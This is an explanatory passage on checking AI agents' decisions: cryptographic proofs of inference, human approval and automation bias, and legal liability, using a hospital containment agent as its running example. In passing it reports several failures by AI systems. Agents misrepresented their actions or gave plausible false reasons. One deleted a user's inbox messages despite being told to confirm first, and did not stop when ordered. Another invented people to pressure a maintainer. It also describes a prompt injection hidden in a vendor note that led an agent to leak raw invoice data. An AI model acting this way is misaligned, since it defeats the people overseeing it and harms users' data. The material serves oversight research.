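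A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it needs no trusted hardware. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes how to use such proofs for AI. A company publishes a hash of its model's parameters, then attaches to each answer a proof that the model with that hash produced it. Customers can verify the proof without seeing the parameters, so the company can keep them secret. Customers still have to trust the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, and someone must have confirmed that the published hash belongs to the right model.

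Such proofs are quick to check but very slow to produce, because each elementary step of the model's computation requires a lot of cryptographic work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more and cites a system that takes around 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with up to 13 billion parameters.

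Wang adapted a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but timed only selected parts of the computation. On an ordinary processor, proving one matrix multiplication took 204,138 seconds, or more than two days, and a single answer requires a great many multiplications. Checking the proof took about a third of a second. Wang expects a version for graphics chips to be faster by several orders of magnitude. The method also required converting the model's numbers to integers, so the proofs apply to the converted model and not to the original. The conversion increased the model's size from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes.

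Other work reduces some of the resources that proofs require. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can share the work, and needs about 6.9 kilobytes of proof per layer. That figure is for layers up to 768 numbers wide, whereas those in DeepSeek-V3 are 7,168 wide. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed for models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but its proofs concern how a company trained a model, not what the model decided.

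A containment agent cannot wait 15 minutes for a proof before it acts. But the hospital could isolate the laptop at once and request a proof only if someone disputed the decision. The record would then have to contain the exact input, the exact output, and any random numbers the model used.

Anchuri and colleagues offer a check that requires less computation and takes milliseconds to prepare. The company running the model puts all the intermediate values of the computation into a Merkle tree and sends the customer the root. The customer picks a random value in the output, asks for the values that fed into it, and recalculates it from them using the true model's parameters. The customer then picks one of those earlier values and repeats the process until reaching the input. A substituted model that behaves very differently will almost certainly fail at one of these steps.

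This method gives up some certainty by checking only a sample of the steps, and some secrecy by revealing part of the model's workings. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the obvious ways of cheating failed, but cleverer ones might still work. The method suits a hospital that wants to catch a supplier using a cheaper model over thousands of requests, but it provides weaker evidence about a single disputed isolation.

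### The same rule for everyone

Even if the insurer is satisfied that version 12 of the rule led the hospital to isolate laptop 114, the nurse who was using it may still complain that the hospital cuts off nurses' laptops immediately but calls senior doctors before cutting off theirs.

She is asking for what *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) calls procedural regularity, which means that an organisation announces rules and applies them consistently. The law review article discusses automated decisions such as which taxpayers to audit and who receives a visa. Publishing everything about such a system is often a bad idea, because tax cheats could use the details to avoid an audit, and the data may be private.

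Kroll and colleagues argue that computer science offers subtler tools than total transparency. A tax authority could use hashes and zero-knowledge proofs like this:

1. Before the tax year, it combines its audit rule with a long random number and publishes the hash. The random number prevents people from finding the rule by hashing guesses.
2. It applies the rule to each tax return.
3. It gives each taxpayer a proof that the rule behind the published hash, applied to that person's return, produced this result.

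Taxpayers can then verify that the authority fixed the rule in advance and applied it to them, without learning what the rule is. A court could inspect the rule in private and confirm that it matches the hash.

Proving that a short rule ran correctly takes far less work than proving the same of a large AI model. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a prototype that proves an agent's request satisfied a policy without revealing the private details. The prototype does not yet tie the proof to the circumstances of the request, such as the state of the machine. The proof also covers only the request, so the hospital would need separate evidence that the console carried out the requested action.

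Consistency is harder to define when an AI model makes the decision. According to the agencies' guidance, an agent may act differently on identical prompts, partly because the model's output involves chance. The hospital could run the same model on every laptop and still isolate only one of two identical machines. It can promise the nurse that the console applies the same limits to everyone, but not that the agent would have made the same decision about a doctor's laptop.

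### What a complete record leaves open

An organisation can announce a bad rule, apply it to everyone and prove that it did. An analyst can use the records to count the mistaken isolations, but the hospital's managers still have to decide how many are acceptable.

Records are also weak evidence of why an AI model acted. Suppose the agent records that it isolated laptop 114 because the laptop had contacted a known malicious address. The signature and the log establish that the agent produced this sentence and that nobody has changed it. Even a zero-knowledge proof would establish only that the model's computation produced both the sentence and the isolation. An odd file name may have triggered the isolation, and the model may have generated the sentence about the address because it was a plausible explanation.

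The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions, and recommend flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. Such a check can catch an agent that reports isolating one laptop when it isolated two. It is much less useful for detecting a false reason for an action the agent did take.

An investigator can test a stated reason by running the same model again with the malicious address removed from its input. Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar when they edited the summary that Mythos 5 relied on. If the model still isolates the laptop, the address probably did not determine the decision. The model may act differently each time, so the investigator needs many runs with the address and many without it. The investigator also needs the complete original input and a working copy of the same model.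 The results would show how much the address usually affects the model's decision, but would not prove why it isolated laptop 114 that night.

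## When human approval counts as a check

The hospital's record for laptop 114 lists approval as "none required". An entry of "Approved by the security manager" would establish only that she pressed a button, though it would look more reassuring. Her approval is a check only if she could have recognised and stopped a mistaken isolation.

People can oversee an agent before, during or after its work. With approval beforehand, the console holds a request until the manager answers. With supervision, the agent acts on its own while a person watches and can interrupt it. With review afterwards, an analyst examines what the agent did and reverses it if necessary. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends all three, with approval reserved for higher-risk actions.

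Isolating laptop 114 took two seconds, so nobody could have interrupted it. Supervision suits longer tasks, such as an hour of working through alerts, and requires a control that stops the agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The hospital's stop button should therefore cancel the agent's credentials instead of sending it another message. Reviewing an action afterwards works well when an analyst can undo it, for example by reconnecting a laptop, but not when the agent has permanently deleted a log.

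### Four conditions

An approval verifies a decision only if the person giving it has:

- the information relevant to the decision;
- enough time to consider it;
- the competence to recognise a mistake;
- real power to refuse.

Suppose the manager's phone wakes her at 2:40 with the message "Isolate laptop 114?" and two buttons. She cannot verify the decision because she doesn't know what the alerts were or whether the laptop controls a medicine cabinet. Coding agents often ask questions like this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

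Even an exact description of the next step can leave out what an approver needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

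The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different kind of prompt. Every volunteer ruled on 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
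| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but the benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. Stating it did better than the full log by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The volunteers also received correct statements of the consequences, but in practice a program has to work these out. The researchers' program detected 89.2% of the violations in a separate test.

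People can lose skills they rarely use. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the plane, and it crashed into the Atlantic. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, mentions a concern after the crash that automation had eroded pilots' skills. A manager who approves an agent's isolations but never investigates an intrusion herself may likewise lose the ability to tell a good isolation from a bad one.

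A manager's power to refuse depends on both the software and her employer. If the console treats a minute's silence as consent, the agent can act without her approval. If she has to justify each refusal in writing but can approve with one tap, she will probably refuse less often than she should. The console must also carry out exactly the action she approved, or the agent could change the target after she answers.

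### 2,000 requests a day

Suppose a large hospital's agents make 2,000 requests a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each:

2,000 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds ≈ 16.7 hours

Two people working eight-hour shifts without a break could not quite get through all the requests. One person would have 14.4 seconds per request, less than the median time in the group that Hossain and colleagues gave the shortest prompts. That group approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

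Requests also arrive in bursts. If a worm infects 25 laptops in ten minutes, one reviewer needs 12.5 minutes to approve isolating them all, and the worm keeps spreading from the laptops still in the queue.

People also get worse at catching dangerous commands as a session goes on. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, testers blocked about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

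Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe and a careful person would approve them too, so this figure alone does not prove that users are careless. The planted commands are stronger evidence of carelessness, although the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic reviewer, which also makes errors.

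Many users have stopped answering prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may find a plan easier to judge than a command, or they may want the work done differently. But approving a plan checks the agent's actions only if the agent follows the plan, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who assume it will.

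### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. An analyst makes an error of commission by approving the isolation of a healthy laptop, and an error of omission by ignoring a nurse's report of strange pop-ups because the agent raised no alert.

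Their report compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles, and both can either leave the decision to fire to a person or fire automatically while a person watches. The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics described its training as rote drills. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the target was a misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in a mode that required a person to confirm the engagement, and the person confirmed it.

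The Navy gave its crews more of the work. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty. Yet three years earlier, in 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

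Two systems and a handful of accidents cannot establish which approach is safer. The Patriot incidents do show that a required confirmation can fail to stop a wrong decision, and the Vincennes case shows that people can also err by disregarding a machine that is right.

### Experiments with security analysts

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a survey of people who work in security operations centres, participants ranked over-reliance on AI as a greater risk than its tendency to invent facts. Most insisted on keeping a human in the loop, although over-reliance makes that human less useful.

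Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured how an agent sold by his employer, Microsoft, affected the judgments of 167 professional analysts. The agent sorts emails reported as phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening malware). Each analyst judged whether each of 25 emails was malicious. One group worked without the agent. Another received its verdicts with short explanations, and was told that its "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% correct. Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each analyst's queue, one of each kind, with plausible explanations.

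When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who had its verdict missed the attack, while 17% of those working without the agent missed the same kind of email. For harmless emails that the agent called malicious, the error rates were 54% with the agent and 48% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the "malicious" verdicts without scrutiny.

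Relying on the agent also prevented some mistakes. Suppose it clears 100 emails and five of them are attacks. At the rates in the experiment, analysts would do roughly this:

| | Attacks caught, out of 5 | Harmless emails wrongly flagged, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| With the agent's verdict | 2.7 | 13 |
| Without it | 4.2 | 33 |

Part of the difference may therefore be reasonable trust in a verdict that is usually right. The explanations for the planted verdicts were also designed to avoid obvious conflicts with the emails, which made the errors hard to spot. Bono recommends that analysts skip the emails the agent has cleared, because reviewing them takes time and adds little protection. But analysts who saw the verdict still caught more than half of the planted attacks, so an organisation that fears a missed attack much more than a false alarm might reasonably keep the review.

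How an agent explains its advice also matters. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 analysts and 12 graduate students judged simulated security alerts with four kinds of explanation. They were right 65% of the time when the AI gave only its confidence, 71% when it gave a short written reason, 78% when it showed what would have changed its conclusion, and 82% when it gave its confidence plus an optional written reason. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically. The study was small, and it had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether any kind of explanation was better than none.

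A reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that they checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed the defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a program called MiDAS to identify people who had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. The program decided many cases and set the penalties with no human involvement. It passed others to an investigator. The state later reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, and published the results in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

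| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

News reports often give a higher error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier stage of the review. At that point, the state had upheld only 1,462 of some 22,000 findings made by computer alone, according to Michigan Public's *Unemployment agency official reassigned after thousands wrongly accused of fraud* (2017). In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The percentages therefore measure wrong accusations of fraud and understate how often the program was right about the overpayment.

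The error rate was about half as high when an investigator took part, but investigators were still involved in roughly 9,900 wrong findings. The state also did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the cases they received may have been stronger to begin with.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging spreads the wages to $500 a week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming. Even a careful investigator who relied on the averaged figures would have reached the same conclusion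 as the program did.

In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and obtained information it had lacked. A phone call from the original investigator might have prevented some of these errors.

In August 2015, Michigan stopped letting the program decide cases alone. By August 2017, the state was refunding more than $20.8 million. A state court approved a $20 million settlement in a separate class action on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that about 3,000 people shared in the settlement.

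### Green's objection to oversight rules

Governments often respond to such failures by requiring a person to oversee the program, as the EU's AI Act does for some systems. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies of this kind and argues that they make matters worse. His argument has three steps:

1. The policies assume that people can notice and correct a program's mistakes.
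2. Research on how people use such programs suggests that they mostly cannot.
3. The requirement therefore leaves the program's faults in place while making it look safe enough to adopt.

A government can defend a faulty program by pointing to the official who approves its decisions, even if it could not defend the program on its merits. That official may also take the blame when something goes wrong.

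Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green on a practical reason for the failures, that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review. Green would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the program at all and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the program.

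Michigan's figures support part of Green's argument. An official who followed a rule requiring an investigator in every case would still have approved thousands of false accusations, because the agency calculated wages incorrectly. But if investigators caused even some of the drop from 85% to 44%, they spared many people a false accusation. His second step is also a generalisation, and some kinds of oversight work better than others.

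### Making approval work better

One reply to Green is to ask for fewer, better-chosen approvals. The hospital could let ordinary code and an automatic reviewer handle routine isolations, and ask a person only about actions that are irreversible or could interrupt care. If that left 40 requests a day, one person could spend five minutes on each and finish in three hours and 20 minutes.

Asking people for approval less often does not by itself make them more careful. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of those seven actions. Another group first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the average number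 of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group let through about 60%.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision to a later prompt, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when prompted. The comparison has some weaknesses, because Yan recruited extra people only for the rule-writing group, and some of the excessive actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the hospital should not expect a shorter list of questions to help unless it also gives the manager better information about each one.

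The hospital can find out whether its approvals work by planting test cases. Once a night, the console could send the manager a clearly wrong request, such as one to isolate the laptop that runs a medicine cabinet, and record her answer without carrying out the request. If she refused 30 in a row, her rate of wrong approvals for cases like these would probably be below 10%. If she approved half of them, the hospital would know not to count her approval as a safeguard. This is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce, although it covers only mistakes that someone thought to plant.

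A third remedy is to show people the evidence before the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied on an AI less when they had to decide before seeing its advice. At the hospital, the manager could review the alerts and the inventory entry on the console and say whether she thinks an intruder controls the laptop before seeing the agent's conclusion. If her answer differed from the agent's, that would be a reason to look more closely.

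This takes longer, because the manager must do some of the analysis herself. Bono's results suggest that an organisation can still keep much of the benefit of an agent. On the original emails, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. About 83% of the gain came from letting the agent choose which emails the analysts reviewed, and 17% from its verdicts and explanations. However, analysts who know how the agent chooses the emails can guess its verdict.

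### What European law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which usually include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision.

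The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who merely signs off on decisions. Guidance from European data protection authorities, which Green discusses, rules this out by requiring human oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements correspond to three of the four conditions above. The guidance does not set a minimum time, but someone with 14 seconds per case could hardly consider all the data.

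The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was poor. The score therefore fell under Article 22 even though a bank employee could formally decide otherwise.

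The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had reasoned similarly in April 2023, when it found that Uber employees' part in dismissing some drivers was little more than symbolic.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had actually been used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling makes it easier for people to contest a decision that a person approved without understanding it, although it does not define human involvement.

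None of these rulings sets a percentage at which relying on a program becomes relying "strongly". Article 22 probably does not apply when the hospital isolates a nurse's laptop overnight, since she can use another. It probably would apply if the hospital suspended her without pay because the agent had linked her account to a data theft. A personnel officer's signature on the suspension would count as human involvement only if the officer had examined the evidence and could have decided to keep her at work.

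## Who answers for a wrong decision

A signature also gives people someone to blame. If the hospital suspended the nurse and the agent's evidence was wrong, the personnel officer's name would be on the letter, even though the mistake began in a program that other people built and configured. Someone might call the officer, the hospital or the software company "responsible" and mean something different each time.

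### Four kinds of responsibility

- **Causing harm** means doing something without which the harm would not have happened.
- **Being responsible for a task** means having the job of seeing that it goes well.
- **Accountability** is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear consequences for it.
- **Liability** is the legal obligation to compensate someone for harm or to pay a penalty for it.

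The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in the 1960s with a story about a sea captain who gets drunk and loses his ship. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety before anything went wrong. A storm can also be responsible for a shipwreck, but only as its cause, because nobody can question a storm or make it pay damages. An AI agent can produce an explanation, but it has no money to pay damages and no job to lose.

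Suppose the hospital's rules require approval before the containment agent isolates a laptop on a surgical ward. One night the agent mistakes a remote-support tool for an intruder's software and asks to isolate laptop 62. The request wakes the on-call manager, who approves it. The nurses use that laptop for drug charts, so a patient receives an antibiotic three hours late, and his infection worsens. Five parties contributed:

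| Party | Contribution to the harm | Task | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Released a model version that often mistakes support tools for malware | Testing the model | Software supplier |
| Software supplier | Moved its agent to that version without retesting it | Supplying an agent that works as described | Hospital |
| Hospital | Relied on the agent at night with one person on call | Patient care | Patient and health regulator |
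| Rule writer | Did not exempt laptops that show drug charts | Writing the isolation rules | Head of IT |
| Approver | Approved the request | Checking requests at night | Security manager |

The patient has probably never heard of the rule writer, so he will ask the hospital for an explanation. He would normally sue the hospital too, because in many countries an employer is liable for its employees' carelessness at work.

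The hospital can then try to recover the money from the supplier. Suppose it pays the patient $300,000, and its contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees ($60,000). The hospital has to cover the other $240,000, even if an investigation finds that the skipped test was the main cause. The AI developer may pay nothing, because it has no contract with the hospital.

### The UK regulators' position

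The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK's regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual users. The regulators hold that an agent's autonomy does not lessen the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, a summary of an earlier DRCF paper, states that no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence.

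The reasoning might go like this:

1. The law gives organisations duties, such as dealing fairly with customers and protecting personal data, whatever tools they use.
2. An organisation that deploys an agent chooses which work to give it and benefits from that work.
3. An agent cannot take over a legal duty, because nobody can fine it or make it pay compensation.
4. Giving an agent more freedom does not transfer the duty to anyone else.

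The organisation therefore keeps the same duty however autonomous its agent is. This reasoning does not depend on the agent being a personal one, so it also applies to the hospital's containment agent.

Other firms may still have duties of their own, and an agent's autonomy may increase what an organisation has to do. Many legal duties require reasonable care, and what is reasonable depends on the risk. A hospital that lets its agent isolate ward laptops without approval may need to test the agent more thoroughly than one that uses it only to sort alerts.

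The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has applied the same principle to AI developers. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that the ICO made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents. One of the ICO's directors said autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The regulator had not found anyone in breach, but it acknowledged that current ways of training models make compliance technically difficult and said it was raising the limits of the law with the government. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what its members expect of firms that bring personal agents to market.

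### When nobody could have predicted the act

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, which its maker and operator cannot predict, so he concluded that it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not fill, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

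The argument is strongest if responsibility requires predicting the particular act. The hospital could not have known that its agent would misread the software on laptop 62. But if tests show that 1% of the agent's isolations are mistaken, and the agent makes 200 a month, the hospital can expect about two mistakes a month. It can prepare for them by keeping paper copies of the drug charts, even without knowing which laptops will be affected.

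Sometimes an agent does a kind of thing that nobody expected. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 exercise, for example, an agent invented several people to put pressure on a software maintainer. It would be harsh to blame the testers for failing to foresee that scheme, but the institute published what happened, so the next organisation to run a similar test would have less of an excuse. The size of Matthias's responsibility gap therefore depends partly on whether organisations report their incidents.

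Liability can also exist without blame. In many legal systems, the keeper of a dangerous animal pays for the injuries it causes even if the keeper was careful. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a Harvard proposal to sort AI agents as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever controls the agent. Such a rule would ensure that the patient was compensated. It would not show that anyone deserved to pay, as Matthias could object, but the regulators' position does not require anyone to deserve blame.

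### Many contributors and a closed model

A second objection is that too many parties contribute to an agent's decision for any one of them to answer for it. According to Digital Watch, the DRCF calls this the "many hands problem". The law firm Wiggin quotes the DRCF's warning that autonomy, cascading errors and opaque exchanges between agents "may make it harder to establish responsibility". SmarterArticles mentions an academic framework in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an agent's work.

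At the hospital, each party could defend its own part. The AI developer might say it never promised to recognise every support tool. The supplier might say customers wanted the new version quickly, and the rule writer might say nobody had mentioned drug charts.

The law usually separates what the victim receives from how the contributors divide the cost. Suppose a court finds the supplier, the developer and the hospital liable for the patient's $300,000 loss and sets their shares at 50%, 30% and 20%. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole sum from any of them. If he collects it from the hospital, the hospital can claim $150,000 from the supplier and $90,000 from the developer. The patient doesn't have to work out who did what before he is paid, but the hospital may lose money if the supplier or developer is bankrupt.

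Assigning tasks in advance also helps. According to Digital Watch's summary, the DRCF envisions model providers helping with monitoring and emergency controls, the firms that build systems adapting those tools to their setting, and deployers overseeing the agent while it runs. Under that division, the supplier would have to retest the agent after a change of model, and the hospital could have put that in the contract.

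The deployer can also object that it cannot inspect the model. The hospital has no access to the model's parameters or training data, and the supplier may not tell it when the model changes. The DRCF's *The future of agentic AI* partly supports this objection, warning that agents may become "black boxes" and that a deployer could fail to comply with consumer, contract and data protection law as a result.

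A hospital without access to the model can still stage attacks, count the mistaken isolations, keep its own records and refuse to buy from a supplier that won't announce changes. If it cannot find out whether an agent is safe enough for a surgical ward, it can keep the agent off that ward. The hospital therefore remains responsible for the decision to deploy an agent, even when it doesn't understand how the agent works.

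The objection is stronger against making the hospital bear the whole cost. A small hospital choosing between two suppliers can't negotiate much, and the developer is far better able to discover that a new version mistakes support tools for malware. It makes sense for the hospital to answer to the patient, but if it had to pay the whole cost, the developer would have little reason to fix the model.

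### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone with very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

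One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Many accounts nonetheless emphasised human error.

The on-call manager who approved the isolation of laptop 62 is in a similar position. Her phone showed the laptop's number and two buttons, and she had no way to learn about the drug charts. If the hospital's report gives "approved in error by the on-call manager" as the cause, nobody will have a reason to examine the supplier's missing test, and the next manager will receive the same prompt. Green expects the same outcome for officials who sign off on decisions under rules that require human oversight.

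Companies are commonly advised to name a human owner for each agent. SmarterArticles reports that 72% of an expert panel agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. One panellist said that term enables "blame laundering with better vocabulary". But naming an owner can move the blame to an employee who did not design the system and cannot stop it, and companies may create more such positions as they follow the advice. The same article describes interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, who had to explain and defend decisions that an AI had made.

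However, the person nearest a failure may have had some control over it. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators criticised Uber's safety practices, which fits Elish's pattern. But the driver also had some control that she did not use. The investigators found that she had been looking at her phone when her job was to watch the road.

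The hospital can use the four conditions for a real approval to tell these cases apart. The more conditions the manager met, the more blame she deserves. If the hospital names an owner for its agent, it should give that person the authority to switch the agent off and the budget to test it.

### How courts and legislatures assign liability

American courts do not treat a computer program as a legal agent. The commentary to the *Restatement of Agency* calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and gives a malfunction the same legal consequences as one in any other tool. A hospital therefore cannot blame its software agent as a separate wrongdoer.

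Calling the agent a tool can also help the hospital. If a human technician carelessly isolates the laptop, the hospital is liable even if it hired and supervised him well. A program cannot be careless in the legal sense, so the patient may have to prove that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising it. Replacing the technician with an agent could therefore make the patient's case harder to win.

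*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on a company's claim that its software was responsible for its own actions. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after the trip. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. A tribunal in British Columbia said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

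The decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal handles small claims. The case was also easy on its facts, because the chatbot was on the airline's own website and a customer could reasonably take its answers as the airline's, much as in cases of apparent authority. A claim over an isolation by the hospital's agent is harder, because the patient never dealt with the agent and must show how the isolation led to his injury.

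California has gone further by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, so the law does not make anyone automatically liable. The hospital could still argue that a late antibiotic did not worsen the infection, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that the supplier was partly at fault.

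The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more demanding for manufacturers. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Software, including AI, now counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it online. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they were careful, and they remain responsible while they control the product through updates.

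The patient would have to prove that the containment agent was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. These rules partly answer the objection about closed models, because they pressure the firm that has the information to disclose it. If both the supplier's agent and the developer's model are defective, the patient can sue either firm for the full amount.

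However, the directive protects only individuals, so the hospital could not use it to recover the cost of cancelled operations. It depends on its contract for that, as many companies did after the CrowdStrike failure. In 2025 the European Commission also dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI.

Michigan's $20 million settlement over false fraud findings followed the more traditional route, in which the state itself paid.

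### Amazon's coding agent

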